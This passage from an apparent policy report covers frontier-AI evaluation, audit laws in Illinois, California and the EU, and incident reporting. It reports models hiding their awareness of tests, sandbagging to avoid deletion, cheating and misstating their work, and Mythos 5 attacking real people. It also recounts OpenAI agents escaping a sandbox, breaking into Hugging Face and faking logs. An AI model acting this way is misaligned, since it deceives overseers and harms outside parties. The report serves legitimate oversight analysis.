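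OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had more control over this post than over the Frontier Risk Report five weeks earlier.

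### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by the same model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (described in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

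AISI's figure includes cases in which the model wondered whether it was being tested but behaved as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to exclude those. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% are the transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to correct the test results.

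Some experiments suggest that models look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers increased it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in November 2026 that added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single artificial task, and few real tests are labelled so plainly.

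Other findings point to smaller effects. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour as "modest" when it assessed its Sonnet 5 model in June 2026. Krywko reports that Transluce told models they were talking to different kinds of people and found small differences on average. The models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length when told they were talking to employees of AI companies.

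Assessors can't reliably detect awareness by reading a model's reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to conceal their awareness better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

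Experts studying the same models can therefore disagree about why one of them behaved well. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in a set of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that came from awareness of the evaluation might not.

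Assessors can also excuse a bad result too easily when a model seems to think it is being tested. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

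One response is to study what models do when they have no reason to suspect a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to find a way to do this because they cannot trust test environments alone. Steinhardt doubts that samples of ordinary use are enough, because they don't reveal a new problem before it happens. Assessors who want to know how a model would handle a rare emergency still have to simulate one.

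### Scores that are too low or too high

A model can score below its true ability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Cheating usually has the opposite effect. AISI uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its tests, but treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, AISI staff accidentally made a security task impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A failing score on that task would not have measured the model's ability.

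People can miss cheating as well. When automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first believed the model's explanations and suspected that the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, but enough to change what the solution did. An assessor who reads only a model's summary of its work could make the same mistake and not discover it.

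A capable model can fail a test because its tools are weak, so a failing score reflects both the model and the tools it was given. An agent needs software to run commands, open files and keep track of a long task, and a model that gets lost with a simple version of that software may succeed with a better one. Assessors need to know how the company itself sets the model up, so documents such as OpenAI's Codex guide can improve an evaluation.

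Too little time can lead to the same error. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack that no model had previously completed. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If its true success rate was 30% and AISI had had time for only three attempts, there was about a one-in-three chance that all three would have failed. AISI might then have reported that the model still could not complete the attack.

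### When the model changes

AISI tested that newer version about a month after Mythos Preview's launch and found that it outperformed the earlier ones. Someone who relied on AISI's first results would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

Evaluators can also measure two models at once without noticing. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, the company's programming software, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Most evaluators reached the model through the interface for other companies' software, where flagged prompts were refused. They had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 try.

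Whether to test the product or the model alone depends on who will use the results. A customer wants to know how well the product will do the job, including its refusals and substitutions. A government worried about someone stealing Fable 5 needs to know what that model can do alone. A single score could mislead both if it isn't clear which of these it measures.

### A checklist for reading an assessment

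The table lists six questions to ask about any published assessment and gives the answers for METR's two. The answers in the last row are inferences from METR's reasoning.

| Question | Frontier Risk Report | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model did the assessor examine? | Each company's most capable internal model at the time | The final version and a "railfree" one |
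| What access did the assessor have? | Raw reasoning and non-public information about internal use and monitoring | Raw reasoning, a guide to Codex and updated questionnaire answers |
| How long was the assessment, and how old are the results? | A four-week window, which closed nine weeks before publication | METR published on the day OpenAI released the model to its first partners |
| Who approved the text? | METR, after companies had approved the use of their non-public information | OpenAI |
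| What did the company withhold? | Any non-public fact it chose, with a note only if METR thought the fact highly relevant | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information; METR reports no change to its conclusions |
| What result would have changed the conclusion? | Agents good enough at stealth and strategy to keep a large rogue deployment running | Other benchmark scores far above the long-term trend |

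An assessor can usually answer the question about withheld material without revealing secrets. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions.

An assessor should write down before testing which result would change the conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used its standard rule of counting cheating as failure and published the result next to the other two. If it had chosen a rule after seeing the results and published only one number, it could have reported any horizon from 11 hours to more than 270, and readers would have had no way to know.

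## Making independent audits a legal duty

METR and the other assessors work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. Illinois will be the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The state House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

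### What Illinois will require

The duty applies to companies over the state's thresholds for computing power and revenue. A company that crosses them later has 90 days to comply, so the company in the earlier example, which crosses them on 1 January 2028, has until 31 March. After that it must hire an auditor every year. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

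The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Few organisations have both this experience and a background in auditing. Latham & Watkins warn that accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the law requires.

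The company chooses the auditor and pays for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns fees from an AI company for other work could also audit that company. The text also doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or stop the auditor's staff from later taking jobs at the company.

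Auditors get access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of all the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can restrict them to reading the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The Act doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over what is necessary.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied with the law
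- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out its rules
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the methods used and the kind of information examined
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

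The company must publish the report and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact the report on the same grounds as its other published documents.

The state gets only the redacted version. If an auditor found that a company had broken its promises about protecting model weights, the company might have a good security reason to remove the details, and then officials would not see them either. The attorney general might still obtain the full report through a lawsuit. Requiring the auditor to describe its methods will help readers judge the audit, but the auditor doesn't have to list what it asked to see and didn't get, which Transluce will do at OpenAI.

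### What a clean report would mean

An Illinois auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law. In the May text, the audit covers only "the requirements of this Section", which deals with the company's framework, transparency reports, confidential summaries on internal use and false statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The law firms Latham & Watkins and Skadden describe the audit as covering the whole Act. A company might pass the narrower audit after failing to report a serious incident, unless the failure also broke its own framework.

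An audit that finds no problems would still be useful. The law makes companies follow their frameworks, so the auditor has to check whether they did. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's critics never saw its evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but an auditor could have examined it. The same section prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare a published summary of a safety test with the full results.

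But a company can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it promises to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons and have a committee review the results. A model shows dangerous knowledge, the committee approves it anyway, and the auditor finds complete records of both steps. Unless the framework required the committee to reject such a model, the company has complied. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, acknowledged this to Dougherty. He said the next step would be outside evaluation of the risks themselves and of whether models are ready for release.

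A clean report also covers only a past period. A company may release several models before the next audit, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test any of them.

### Outside evaluation under the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to what Wisor wants. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who reviews the company's conduct, these evaluators examine the model's capabilities.

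The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

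The second exception is practical because there are so few assessors, but it also gives companies less reason to help new ones get started. The AI Office provides some protection against misuse. A company must send it any reports by outside evaluators, or explain why there are none, and the office can evaluate the model itself.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California has passed two laws about auditors without making any AI company hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

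SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing them, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and any relevant changes to their funding. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to use a designated organisation.

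AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, it will be illegal to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It would presumably include a check on whether a company is following SB 53, but not a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability.

Registration will not prove that an auditor is competent. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes information that auditors must file and rules they must follow, but no test of their skill. Lawmakers also weakened the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as it ends. A broader rule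 against relationships likely to impair independence may cover some of these cases.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. Conflicting rules are a real risk, though SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and avoid duplicate audits. OpenAI supported both laws.

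Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### Bills that would go further

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. It would also require companies to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. An investor-funded laboratory that spent this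 much could no longer avoid the heavier duties because it had little revenue.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, sponsors the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would let state officials order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text.

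A second California bill introduced that day, SB 27, would make companies publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers, and would require independent verification of the figures. The bill would legally require a version of the computing-power accounting that Brundage and colleagues want from auditors.

Massachusetts could require independent testing sooner. In July 2026 its Senate passed a provision that would have outside evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the provision is part of an economic development bill and is missing from the House version. The bill dies if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

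The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. OpenAI endorsed that requirement, but not the whole bill, in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that the act would set no binding federal safety standards, which leaves open what an auditor would measure a company against.

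Two other proposals rely more on the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance |
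| EU Code of Practice | Operating, for companies that sign | Independent tests of models, with exceptions |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | None required; the state designates expert auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 2029 | None required; auditors of legal compliance must register |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | None required; a study of licensing |
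| California ASSURE Act | Introduced on 7 December | State-assigned evaluators inside companies |
| Massachusetts provision | Passed by the Senate only | Independent tests for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Independent audits |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year but suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If Congress passed the draft in that form, it could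 suspend the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place.

Illinois officials can designate federal rules that companies may follow instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can find one that understands its systems and start the audit quickly, but it can also pick the most lenient one. The Illinois text does not prevent a company from replacing an auditor who wrote a critical report with a more lenient one the next year.

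If the state assigned auditors, as in the ASSURE Act, companies could no longer shop around, but officials would gain influence over who examines a company they may also be suing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes an intermediary that would accredit and fund evaluators, to end reliance on assessors chosen by the companies.

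The companies could still pay for audits through a common fund. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its law among large developers, and a state could collect money for audits the same way. Whoever ran the fund would need protection from pressure by the industry and politicians.

### Who checks the auditors, and against which standard

Illinois won't license auditors or approve a company's choice of auditor. California will do more, but its criteria aren't due until the day the first Illinois audits can begin, and its registry doesn't have to open until a year after that. California's agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer a case to the attorney general. Neither SB 813 nor the digest of AB 1405 provides for officials to recheck a sample of finished audits, so officials would depend on somebody noticing a bad one, which is hard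 when the evidence is confidential.

An audit also needs a standard for how the auditor works. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that phrase comes from financial auditing, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company had "substantially" complied. But waiting for a finished standard would leave companies without auditors for longer, and early audits may be the best way to learn what a standard needs to contain.

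Setting a standard for safety itself is harder. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, identifies three obstacles to effective assessment. It is hard to design tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most. The Center thinks outside assessment could still reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that internal reviews lack, if lawmakers design the rules carefully.

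Under the Illinois approach, an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without deciding whether it was the right test. That makes the audit feasible by 2028 despite those obstacles, but it leaves all three problems to the company, which chooses the risks, tests and thresholds when it writes its framework.

### Whether an audit protects a company in court

An earlier version of SB 813 might have protected developers of certified models from some lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would give companies a strong reason to volunteer for audits, but it would also make a leniently granted certificate very valuable. People harmed by a certified model could find it harder to win compensation, even if the auditor had missed something obvious.

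Under California's compromise, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can use the audit to argue that it was careful, and the other side can argue that the audit was too narrow or out of date. Illinois offers audited companies no special protection. Its audit duty doesn't limit anyone's rights under other laws, but it doesn't give private citizens a new right to sue either.

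### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already requires audits of some software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

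The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

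*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined whether employers were obeying the law. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, looking for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. City rules narrow this to cases in which the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no special weight, and then publish nothing. Someone looking at the website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one outside the law's definition or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues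 call this "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using them or decided that the law didn't apply. A sample of 18 that the employers effectively chose themselves is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, which are a weak basis for enforcement because rejected candidates seldom know that software scored them. It received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, operators misdirected 75% of their calls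 about the tools. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

### Which of these faults Illinois avoids

Illinois does best on coverage. Its law applies to any company over the computing and revenue thresholds, so a company can't avoid it by describing how much weight its staff give to a model. Only a few companies are likely to exceed them, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed ownership statements. If a company on the list hasn't posted an audit report on its website by the end of 2029, anyone will be able to see that something is wrong.

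Illinois also makes it harder to withhold a bad result. An employer in New York City can abandon a tool after an unfavourable audit and never publish, whereas in Illinois the 30-day deadline starts when the company receives the report. Writing for Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies run a trial audit before the duty begins, to find and fix problems. A trial audit, which the law doesn't require companies to publish, could improve their conduct, but the first public report would then describe a company that had already practised.

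Enforcement in Illinois may be little better than in New York City. Only the attorney general can sue, and the law doesn't require officials to test the auditors' conclusions the way the comptroller did when it rechecked the 32 companies. Officials would find such a check difficult with only a redacted report.

Illinois also leaves companies some of the discretion that weakened Local Law 144. A developer's framework explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. If the developer sets a high threshold, it can update a model repeatedly without publishing new safety results, and an auditor may still find that the developer followed its own rule.

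## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

State laws also require AI companies to report serious incidents to officials within days, long before an annual audit would uncover them. The laws protect some employees who report information a company has withheld. Only California's rules were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a state official concluded that they did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

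### What companies must report, and how fast

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
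- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the last kind can occur without harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), records that legislators had responded to opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

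Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Business groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within California's 15-day deadline. The law largely addresses this objection by letting companies amend their reports later.

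| | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Yearly summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days | From January 2027 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2028 |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | By January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None required |

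If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the company 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The reporting period in the Illinois General Assembly's May text also begins at reasonable belief.

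The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the Code of Practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

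### What stays secret

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first consider trade secrets and security, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires it to send the summary to the governor and legislature, and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) predicts that the office will publish it. The summary could show how many reports officials received, which kinds of incident they concerned and how many involved internal use. Even the number of reports would be new information. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs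 the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The summary will not reveal which company had an incident, and readers may not learn whether the company fixed the cause. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above the threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. With so few companies, a detailed account of one incident could identify the company involved, so officials may have to omit facts that would help others prevent similar incidents. If the summary reports no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred, companies failed to notice them or the definition excluded them.

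### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew, and when

The agents were taking a hacking test, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure their ability. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

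| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication by an agent and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage, then resumed testing |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and extended their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
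| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI led it to investigate unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. The company had already told law enforcement about the incident.

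The two sides' accounts of who noticed first can be reconciled. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face announced it. By OpenAI's own dates, its alert came three days after that announcement. OpenAI's team may well have found the agents on its own systems, but Hugging Face had by then detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

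OpenAI did not mention in its July disclosure what its team had seen in May. In August, the company explained that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not known about the agents' communication or understood its significance. It also found that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

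Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the two groups' investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the incident. The public therefore depends on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew in May.

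### Whether the law required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four categories.

| Category | The facts | Was a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights that causes death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No deaths, and no sign of damage near $1 billion | No |
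| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| Deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR and Redwood | Arguable |

The deception category is harder to rule out. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking and had not asked the agents to deceive the company or leave the test environment. The agents' behaviour in May occurred during training, not an evaluation.

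OpenAI could still argue that the incident did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", since stealing test answers is far less serious than killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. Cal OES correctly told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that doesn't settle whether this incident was reportable.

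The same argument would arise in New York and Illinois, because their definitions match California's and only their deadlines differ. If the incident had qualified and both states' laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report it there and until 4 August in California, counting from the day it made the connection to Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July, before either deadline.

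A broader definition of a reportable incident would have helped most in May, when the OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access. California's 15-day deadline would have required the company to report it by mid-June, about a month before the intrusion. Officials had no power to make OpenAI stop testing, but someone at the company would have had to explain the behaviour in writing, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July might have known about it.

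The EU code fits this incident better, since its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is injured. OpenAI has signed the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. But OpenAI could have argued that the code did not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

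According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and it promised to share its technical report with them. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that several states had by then written to demand more openness, and that Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws. A reporting law could have required OpenAI to give state officials the information they had to ask for.

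Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

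### Near misses and missing numbers

An incident in which nobody is hurt can reveal the same fault as one that kills people. SB 53's definition of an incident lets companies decide whether to report most of these near misses. Anthropic chose to disclose the four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Meta has disclosed similar incidents. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

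Some near misses go unreported because nobody at the company notices them. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its four cases. Sometimes staff notice something but don't recognise it as an incident, as happened at OpenAI in May. A company may also understand what happened but decide that the law doesn't apply. Officials who receive no report can't tell which of these happened. The company that searches hardest may also look the most dangerous, because it finds more incidents to report.

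To interpret a count of incidents, readers also need a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents attempted. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks, but in a billion they might show that the safeguards usually work. No state has to request this number on its reporting form. Anthropic's first search found about one case per 47,000 transcripts, but a far larger search found no others as severe, so the rate across all its agents' work is probably much lower. Readers could not have known this from the number of cases alone.

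A crash in 1974 showed the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. That year, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the US aviation regulator set up a reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but because reporting is voluntary,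 it warns against using them to calculate how often a problem occurs.

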